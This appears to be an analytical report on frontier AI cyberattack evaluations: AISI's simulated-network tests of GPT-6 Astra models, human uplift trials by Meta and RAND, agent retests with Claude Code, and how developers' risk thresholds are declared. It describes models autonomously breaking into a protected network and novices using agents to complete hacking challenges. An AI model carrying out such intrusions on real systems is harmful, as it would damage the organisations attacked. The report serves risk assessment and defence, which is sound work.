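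Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
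| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which makes a true success rate below about 74% unlikely but doesn't prove that it always succeeds. It was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, and its runs cost about 40% as much. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI allowed on "The Last Ones", where the best model in May failed four times in ten.

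Help Net Security reports that the two successful models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own software tools. AISI said that none of its earlier ranges had produced this behaviour, and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The design of the range may explain part of the change. When a designer has planted a known type of weakness, a model can succeed by recognising it and has less need for original research.

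### The head start and other test conditions

AISI meant the models to begin outside the protected part of the network, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The models could therefore skip the stage in which an attacker breaks in from outside. Diario TI says that AISI's own review had missed the mistake.

The mistake weakens the result because it left AISI without evidence about the break-in itself. The models still had to take control of the research section, starting inside the network without a password. "The Last Ones" also starts after someone has gained access, so the comparison between the two ranges remains reasonable. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network, which would show how much of the models' success depended on starting inside.

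Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a well-defended company:

- AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public versions.
- Automated protection ran on the simulated computers, but no person or AI system was watching the network and responding to attacks.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they worked badly inside the simulation.
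- The computers ran with security updates from before September 2026.

The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days, and GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice the attack and disconnect the affected computers. But a five-hour attack could start and finish overnight.

Some evidence also suggests that models were not getting better at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared OpenAI's models on Irregular's own tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. "Zero Energy" had no defenders to evade, so weak evasion would hardly have affected the result.

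Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI, which calls "Zero Energy" a hardened network, because the two organisations may mean different things by the word. AISI's network had some of its protections switched off and nobody monitoring it. Together, the two evaluations suggest that GPT-6 Astra could beat careful but incomplete defences, and that stronger ones could still stop it.

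Other conditions made the models' task harder. The range had no internet access, so the models could not look up published research or download tools. No human steered them, and AISI thinks human direction, better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The simulated network also differed from real ones in ways whose effect is hard to predict. It was small, ran entirely on the company's own computers without cloud services, and had neither real users nor the old systems that most organisations accumulate. Attackers can trick real users and exploit old systems, but cloud providers may add monitoring that "Zero Energy" lacked.

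AISI presents its results as a minimum, and Engadget quotes it as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". That is a fair inference about the models' skill, given the limited budget for instructions and tools. However, the results do not set a minimum for the danger to a particular company, because the head start and the missing defences both helped the models.

### A forecast that failed

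AISI spent five months building the "Zero Energy" range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was able to. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. According to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (CursDeGuvernare), AISI acknowledges that cyber progress in 2026 outpaced its forecasts, even though it kept revising them upwards during the year.

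This is useful evidence, because AISI knew the range and the models' recent history better than almost anyone. But the forecast may have failed because the models improved faster than AISI expected or because the range was easier than AISI believed. The router mistake certainly made the range easier. Running the same models on the corrected range would help show how much each factor contributed.

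Building a range also takes long enough for the models to change. AISI spent five months on "Zero Energy", slightly longer than its February estimate of the doubling time for isolated tasks.

### How close the failed runs came

Press coverage of "Zero Energy" reports whether each model succeeded and the times, tokens and costs of successful runs, but it doesn't give step counts like those for "The Last Ones". The times, tokens and costs show a clear improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which success rates alone would not show because both models succeeded in every run. But they don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. It may have got stuck on the last obstacle in every run, or it may have made almost no progress.

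Steps are harder to define on this range because AISI planted no route, so runs could have taken different ones. AISI could still record broader milestones, such as whether a run gained control in the office, management or research section. Recording these for GPT-5.6 Sol would help more than any further successful run to show whether the change between the two models was sudden.

Irregular provides the nearest substitute, since it gave both models the same isolated tasks. On simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On finding and exploiting software weaknesses, they averaged 85% and 100%. These gaps are much smaller than the one on "Zero Energy", which was between no successes and eleven out of eleven. That would make sense if GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the necessary skills but lacked one that every successful run required. But the isolated tasks are weak evidence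 for this, because GPT-6 Astra's scores were at the ceiling, which could hide a much larger difference.

### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

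His main claim is that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This relies on the NCSC's experience as well as on AISI's test, since Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The absence of defenders in "Zero Energy" also matters less here, because a company with poor basic security is unlikely to have a skilled team watching its network all night. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that these attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

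Haigh also expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to the Astra models during 2027. The lag of four to six months that he cited from AISI would mean an open model matching GPT-6 Astra between January and March 2027 and GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May. His broader estimate is sensibly cautious, since AISI warned in July against treating the lag as a forecast. If open models do catch up, safeguards will offer much less protection.

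Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He recommended that they take systems off the internet where they can, install security updates within hours instead of days, and replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they can't update or monitor. He also recommended continuous monitoring and plans for isolating and restoring computers after a break-in. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent.

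## People attempting cyberattacks with and without AI

AISI's ranges measure what models can do alone. Measuring how much they help a human attacker requires a trial with people. Meta ran one in 2024, and RAND ran a larger one for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Neither found a statistically significant increase in completed attacks. A few months later, RAND gave the same challenges to newer models with hardly any human help, and the models solved all of them.

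### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Meta tested Llama 3 405B, the largest of its open-weight Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes a trial with 62 Meta employees. Half had professional or competitive hacking experience. The other half, the novices, could use a command line but had no such experience.

Each person spent an hour attacking a practice computer with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one with a search engine and Llama without safety filters. Researchers tracked progress through four phases: finding out what services the computer ran, finding a weakness, getting in, and taking full control.

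| Group | Phases completed with Llama, compared with search alone | Average time saved per phase | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 39 against 32 (22% more) | 9 min 12 s | 0.34 |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s | 0.75 |

The 31 novices averaged about one phase each in the hour without Llama and 1.3 in the hour with it, out of a possible four. None took full control of a computer in either hour.

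The study's design makes even this small gain hard to interpret. Meta randomized which computer each person attacked first, but everyone used Llama in the second hour. Practice from the first hour could have made Llama look more helpful than it was. Time pressure could have made it look less helpful, because some sessions may have run into people's next meetings. One participant also waited for Llama to finish long answers so the researchers would have the complete text.

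Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in the main text of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's general paper on the models, calls it insignificant. The appendix to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* treats the 22% gain more carefully, stating that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the difference came from the model, chance or bias in the design. The appendix's reading is better because the trial was so small.

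Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with Llama, but participants' ratings were only very weakly correlated with the time they had saved.

Meta also tested Llama without a person, in 85 runs of a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows computer. The model found running services but never managed to exploit a weakness. The two tests aren't directly comparable because their targets differed, but there is no sign that the people in the trial kept a capable model from doing better.

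### RAND's trial with 157 people

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, avoided the problem of order by randomly giving half of their 157 participants access to AI and putting the rest in control groups without it. The participants were novices and more technical people, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Those with access used models as chatbots, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

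Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of challenges leading to a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

The result was clearest on the easiest chain, where AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. RAND suggests that this may be "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers more, but it calls the evidence limited and its uplift estimates generally insignificant.

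A rough calculation shows that a trial of this size can settle little. If half the participants were novices, each group would have about 39 people. If AI raised novices' success rate from 20% to 38%, the difference would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time. It is harder still to establish that novices gained more (18 points) than technical participants (5 points), because that compares two uncertain estimates. With four groups of 39, a difference of 13 points or more between the two gains would appear over a third of the time even if AI helped both kinds of participant equally. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy chain.

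So an 18-point gain for novices is quite possible, and it would matter, since it means almost one more success for every five people who try. The evidence from the harder chains is firmer. Almost no one completed them, so any help the 2025 chatbots gave was not enough.

### Where the chatbots helped

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If AI had improved their execution of every task, the benefit should have lasted through the later questions. Meta's results may show the same pattern. The largest apparent gap between novices with and without Llama was in finding a weakness, the second of the four phases, but that gap was not significant either.

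AI help at the start of an attack does little for an attacker who gets stuck halfway. But it could increase the number of people who seriously attempt one, and RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. It also recommends that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little more help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. An average across all the questions in a chain could hide a small gain on a bottleneck task.

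Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. If AI allowed some slower novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, the comparison would understate how much time it saved.

The models also refused at least one request from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND found that the refusals made people less efficient. The trial therefore measured the help available from public chatbots with their safeguards on, whereas Meta had removed that obstacle. It is unknown how much more the same models could have helped without refusals. Comparing people who met refusals with those who did not would not answer this, because the people who got furthest may also have asked the most suspicious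 questions.

### The retest with an agent

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, about nine months after the newest models in it came out. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* what happened when they tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run commands on a user's computer. They used the publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6.

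The models solved each challenge in less than an hour, and the whole set cost under $20 in model fees. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They intervened minimally, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

Some of the times and costs may be too low because, in at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target. RAND also presents this as a danger, because an agent could exploit an earlier break-in that a company had not fully cleaned up. A successful solution doesn't establish how often a model would succeed. Even so, only a very large error would close the gap between nearly everyone failing for hours and success in under an hour.

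### Three changes at once

Because RAND reused the challenges, easier tasks can't explain the improvement. But three other things changed together.

Newer models must account for part of the improvement. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, while the trial's participants had models from August 2025 or earlier, and models improved between generations on AISI's tests.

The AI was also doing the work itself instead of advising a person. A person using a chatbot has to describe the problem, carry out the suggestion, notice what went wrong and report it accurately. In Meta's trial, people copied text between the chatbot and the computer they were using. A novice who leaves out the informative line of an error message will get worse advice. An agent runs the command itself, sees the full result and tries again.

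Finally, the person was no longer the limiting factor. People get tired, give up, misunderstand instructions and ignore good suggestions. In biology, novices using AI often scored below the best model working alone. Some of the models in RAND's trial might also have done better without the participants.

The retest can't show how much each change contributed. Separating them would take two more groups of people attempting the same challenges:

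| Compare | With | Change isolated |
|---|---|---|
| People with 2025 chatbots (RAND's trial) | People with 2026 chatbots (missing) | Newer model |
| People with 2026 chatbots (missing) | People with 2026 agents (missing) | AI that acts instead of advising |
| People with 2026 agents (missing) | 2026 agent almost alone (RAND's retest) | Removal of the person |

RAND could also run a much cheaper experiment, using the models from its trial as agents on the same challenges. If o3 or Opus 4.1 solved the harder chains alone, the chatbot format and the human user would have been the main obstacles in 2025. If they failed, better models would mostly explain the later results. Both explanations may be partly right, since AI agents had already done well at the hacking competition in March 2025, and some of RAND's easier challenges may have been within their reach before its trial began.

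### Whether a solo run counts as human uplift

A model's solo run does not count as uplift by the usual definition, because nobody's performance changed in the retest. RAND measured the model's capability score on tasks for which it happened to have good human results.

Still, if the agent needs only a plain request, a novice who makes that request should score about as well as the agent. On the harder chains, where almost everyone failed, the uplift could then be close to 100 percentage points. This inference is more reliable for hacking challenges than for biology, because a hacking challenge shows whether an attempt worked. The agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and the novice doesn't need to judge its reasoning. In biology, a novice who gets two conflicting answers about a failed experiment has to choose between them.

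The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers still did a few things themselves. They installed the tool, chose the target, recognized when a process had hung and knew that the challenge was solvable. RAND acknowledges that installing and running Claude Code may daunt some non-technical people, but adds that chatbots can help. Someone who doubts the agent, interrupts it or gives it a bad idea could also do worse than the agent alone. Testing a few dozen novices with the same tool would show how much these things matter.

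The closest evidence comes from *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026), which follows one of its own researchers, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, as she used CAI, a framework for AI hacking agents that was new to her. She solved four of five competition challenges. The one she missed was also the hardest for the competition entrants in the comparison, and only one in four of them had solved it. This supports the idea that a novice can get most of an agent's value, but one motivated researcher with an engineering background does not represent novices well.

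Expertise also seems to matter when people use agents for ordinary work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A hacking challenge supplies the target and the goal, so it removes much of the planning a real attacker would have to do. RAND's retest may therefore be weaker evidence about choosing a worthwhile victim than about breaking into a known weak one.

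### Competitions and real attackers

Hacking competitions involve many more people, but they do not randomly assign who uses AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. It compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

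Overall, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was 1.69 times. According to Hack The Box, the company that ran the contest, the advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.89 times. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

The shrinking advantage among stronger teams resembles the difference between RAND's novices and technical participants, but it could also come from who entered. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and many may hardly have tried, whereas teams that had set up an AI agent were probably more committed. Comparing only the top teams removes many of the casual entrants, so the ratio would fall even if AI helped everyone equally. Hack The Box cautioned that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better" (ITPro, *Top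 security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, 2026).

Records of misuse cover real attackers but have no control group. Anthropic found that the least-skilled malicious actors in its data used about 16 distinct techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. It attributes this to AI now doing technical work for them. That fits RAND's retest, but the attempted techniques may not have worked, and the data can include only people Anthropic noticed.

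Anthropic also found no correlation between an actor's risk level and whether they used a chat interface or Claude Code. This is a reason not to assume that agents alone turn novices into dangerous attackers. But it is weak evidence against RAND's result, because people choose their own tools and a skilled attacker may need only a chatbot.

Sperisen and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", which goes further than any of this evidence. The retest supports the claim for vulnerable computers that nobody is defending, but it doesn't cover what happens when a security team notices the attack. Sperisen and colleagues accept that tests of attack alone also leave out whatever help AI gives defenders. They recommend exercises with active defenders, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders'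 skill.

Part of the defenders' work is easier to test. *Helpful or Harmful* (2026) describes an experiment in which people have 30 minutes to find and repair a weakness in code from a real project. Each participant works on two pieces of code with an AI assistant and two without, and can search the web throughout. Some participants get each piece of code with the assistant and others get it without, so differences in difficulty between the pieces should not be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

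## How yes-or-no risk thresholds turn gradual gains into steps

RAND's retest of its hacking challenges measured times, costs and the number of challenges solved, and nearly all the other evidence since 2023 is also a matter of degree. A threshold determination reduces this evidence to a yes or a no, so it can change from no to yes between one release and the next even when the underlying scores rise no faster than before.

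### What the levels mean

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels for each area of risk. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used numbered levels. A model that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction needed a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Since February 2026, the policy has instead set thresholds for particular dangers, including CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its equivalents critical capability levels.

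| Level | Area | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biology | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | Biology | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a dangerous agent with no human involved |
| OpenAI, High | Cyber | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
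| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a single broad goal |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 and CB-1 | Weapons | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require |
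| Google DeepMind, first levels (early 2025) | Weapons and cyber | Significantly assist a poorly resourced actor towards a mass-casualty event, or make high-impact cyberattacks far cheaper |

The OpenAI definitions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and those of CB-1 and CB-2 from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Most of these definitions depend on a word of degree, such as "meaningful", "significantly" or "many". They also use different baselines. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, while Anthropic has measured it against those of 2023. The same model therefore gives more help by OpenAI's standard, and would reach High before CB-1 if "meaningful" and "significantly" meant the same amount of help.

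The policies differ more on hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February 2026, had about the same time horizon on hacking tasks. OpenAI declared that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to declare. The declarations alone would therefore show a step only at OpenAI.

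### One verdict from many results

OpenAI says that before a major release, its staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a level. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has reached the level or that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. It considers how much it trusts each test and applies what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". The company's leadership can then approve or reject the group's recommendations.

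Anthropic, for example, had a lot to reconcile when it made its decision about two models it released together in May 2025. It had set a threshold for each of its main tests.

| Test | Bar | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning by novices | Uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology project 1 | Below 0.50 no concern, above 0.80 points to ASL-3 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
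| Virology project 2 | The same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four LAB-Bench tests | Human level on all four | Not reached | Reached on three |

Anthropic had no formula for combining these rows. If passing one threshold had been enough, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have qualified in February 2025, because it also outscored the virologists. If Anthropic had required a model to pass all of them, even Opus 4 would not have qualified. With the same scores, the choice between these two reasonable-sounding rules moves the date of the first qualifying model by at least one generation.

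Anthropic followed neither rule. It discounted the virology test because even the older model had passed it, and distrusted the weapons questions because human graders had marked them inconsistently. Deloitte's specialists had found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. That seems a fair reading of the table, although Sonnet 4 also fell in the middle zone on both virology projects, and Anthropic's own rule called for more evaluation in that zone.

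### The declarations since 2025

| Date | Model | Level | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-3 | Not required |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Applied as a precaution |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (cyber) and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (weapons) | Google's first critical capability levels | Early warning only |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated as High, as a precaution |
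| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | Likely crossed |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | "Cannot rule out" |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 and CB-2 | At CB-1, not at CB-2 |

Google DeepMind sets an alert score below each of its levels. An early warning means that a model has reached the alert score and the company should prepare, not that the model has reached the level itself.

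Most of the other entries are precautions. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the protections, but its policy called for stronger safeguards if it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. OpenAI's declaration of 1 September was the first in the table to state plainly that a model had met the definition.

Readers can easily confuse a model that has reached ASL-3 with one that Anthropic is treating as if it had. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how the two differed. The confusion comes partly from the label, because "ASL" referred to both models and safeguards until October 2024 and has referred only to safeguards since. Strictly speaking, Opus 4 had ASL-3 protections but was not an "ASL-3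 model".

### An invented series of releases

Suppose a company gives every release the same test of dangerous ability. The first release scores 40, and each later one scores 5 points more than the one before. The test can be wrong by up to 8 points either way. The company's policy sets the risk threshold at 60.

| Release | Score | Possible true level | Can the company rule out 60? | Has it established 60? |
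|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32–48 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 45 | 37–53 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50 | 42–58 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 55 | 47–63 | No | No |
| 5 | 60 | 52–68 | No | No |
| 6 | 65 | 57–73 | No | No |
| 7 | 70 | 62–78 | No | Yes |

A cautious company acts at release 4, when it can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, while a company that waits for proof acts at release 7. If releases are two or three months apart, as Anthropic's major ones were between November 2025 and June 2026, the second company acts six to nine months later.

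Either way, the declaration looks like a jump. Release 4's official status changes even though it is only 5 points better than release 3, the same improvement as in every other release. Release 6 has the same status as release 4 despite being 10 points better.

Small changes to the rules move both dates.

| Change to the example | Company can no longer rule it out | Company has established it |
|---|---|---|
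| None | Release 4 | Release 7 |
| The company must also be able to rule out the next release | Release 3 | Release 7 |
| The company raises the threshold from 60 to 70 | Release 6 | Release 9 |
| A better test halves the error to 4 points | Release 5 | Release 6 |
| The wording is vague, and readers place the threshold anywhere from 55 to 65 | Releases 3 to 5 | Releases 6 to 8 |

The second row resembles a former Anthropic rule. The company's 2023 policy called for a safety buffer so that a model would not cross a threshold before the next round of tests. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the specific figure for the buffer, saying nobody could yet predict how large it should be.

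The row for a better test matters most in practice. A more accurate test delays the cautious declaration and brings forward the firm one, which shortens the period of doubt from three releases to one. A cautious company therefore has a commercial reason to pay for better tests, because they may keep it from applying safeguards too early, while a company that waits for proof has the opposite incentive.

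### Long doubt in biology, short doubt in cyber

Anthropic (2026) calls the period between releases 4 and 7 the "zone of ambiguity". When it rewrote its policy that February, it said that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. It had supported Active Site's laboratory trial hoping for a clearer answer, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

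Going by Anthropic's declarations, the doubt about whether its models had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known biological weapons, lasted about 11 months. It began no later than May 2025 with Opus 4. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's thresholds, Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1 in April 2026, so some doubt remained.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical level. By 1 September, 25 days after the first publication, OpenAI had decided that it did.

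Test error is one likely reason for the difference. Testers can check a hacking result within hours, but not whether a written plan would help a novice in a laboratory. Biology therefore has the wider error of the original example, while cyber is closer to the version with the better test. The companies' incentives may also have contributed. OpenAI had a model waiting for release and a strong reason to settle the question quickly, whereas Anthropic had already applied the safeguards for known weapons and had little to gain from a firm answer.

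Ambiguity also affects thresholds unrelated to weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Scores on either side of a declaration

If declarations followed jumps in ability, the declared model should stand out from its neighbours. Three cases give three different answers.

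For Claude Opus 4, the best comparison is the count of critical failures in Anthropic's virus-protocol trial.

| Model | Date | ASL-3 safeguards | Average critical failures | Change per month since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No | 9.6 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes | 8.4 | −0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 5.8 | −0.43 |

The failures fell at almost the same rate before and after the May 2025 declaration. The larger improvement came with Opus 4.5, whose status didn't change. Participants using Opus 4.5 had more days to work than those using Opus 4, so the rates match partly by luck, but the series shows no turning point in May 2025. In the novices' planning trial, Opus 4 had a clear lead over Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4 is a smaller model released on the same day, so the gap isn't evidence of a sudden change over time.

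OpenAI declared GPT-5.3-Codex High in cyber in February 2026, between two larger gains in measured capability. The score on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks had already risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025 without a High declaration. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 became the first OpenAI model to finish AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones". OpenAI's cyber rating did not rise above High until Astra, so the High rating covered both a model released before any had finished that network and one that finished it three times in ten.

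GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a declaration that marked a real jump. Astra solved "Zero Energy" in every completed run, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that Astra wrote working exploits for recently disclosed browser flaws far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text. But the gap between the two models was much smaller on Irregular's isolated tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra then cut the median time on "Zero Energy" by nearly two-thirds, but its risk level couldn't reflect that improvement because OpenAI has no level above Critical.

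Astra also moved from "cannot rule out" to "reached" in less than a month. OpenAI may have kept training the model in that time, but the company attributes the new finding to further evidence and evaluations. The status changed mostly because OpenAI learned more about the model.

### When the wording moves

Anthropic rewrote CB-2 on 26 May 2026, a month after Mythos Preview and shortly before it released Mythos 5.

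| | February 2026 | From 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | "Significantly help" them | Stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic describes the new CB-2 wording as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That is hard to accept, because the wording raises the bar for capability and lowers it for scale of harm. Replacing a team's best scientist is harder than significantly helping the team. Either change could affect whether a model meets the threshold, and the text alone doesn't show which matters more.

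In the Mythos 5 tests reported in June, the teams' ratings of moderate to high uplift seem to address the February question, while the crop-protection exercise, which compared generalists with specialists, addresses the May question. The May wording is better in one respect, because a trial can check what it describes. But the "not at CB-2" findings from February and September answer different questions, so treating them as one series would overstate the continuity between them.

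In April 2025, OpenAI removed the two lowest of its four risk levels, "low" and "medium", on the grounds that they played no operational part. A model that improves steadily now shows no change in official status until it reaches High. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the first version, Zvi Mowshowitz had called the document very vague in places and thought its Critical thresholds were too high, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 delays even a cautious company by two releases.

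Scoring rules can change, just as definitions can. Anthropic first reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about 2.1 times uplift in its planning trial, according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Three months later, the figure was 1.53 on Deloitte's updated rubric, while Anthropic's limit stayed at 2.8. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's result by the same proportion, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5 instead of 2.53, well above that limit. Nobody knows whether the proportion would have held.

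Vague wording also makes it unclear how much evidence is enough. The Critical threshold in cyber requires exploits in "many" hardened systems or novel attacks on "hardened" targets. OpenAI supported its finding with working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and with two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during a test. It is unclear whether two kinds of target count as "many", and Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. A strict reader could conclude that Astra had not quite met the definition. OpenAI's broader reading is safer for a model that finds unknown flaws unaided, but the framework would have allowed either reading.

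### What a declaration changes

Threshold declarations matter even when capabilities improve gradually, because they determine what outsiders can get from a model and how its developer has to guard it, both of which change abruptly.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic put filters on Opus 4 that check users' requests and the model's replies as they are written, and block a narrow class of weapons content. It also described more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights, so a thief copying such a large file would probably trigger an alarm before finishing. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 the same day under the older safeguards. It said it might remove the new protections if it later found that Opus 4 did not need them. Nine months later, Anthropic reported that it had kept improving them, and it counted them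 among its policy's successes.

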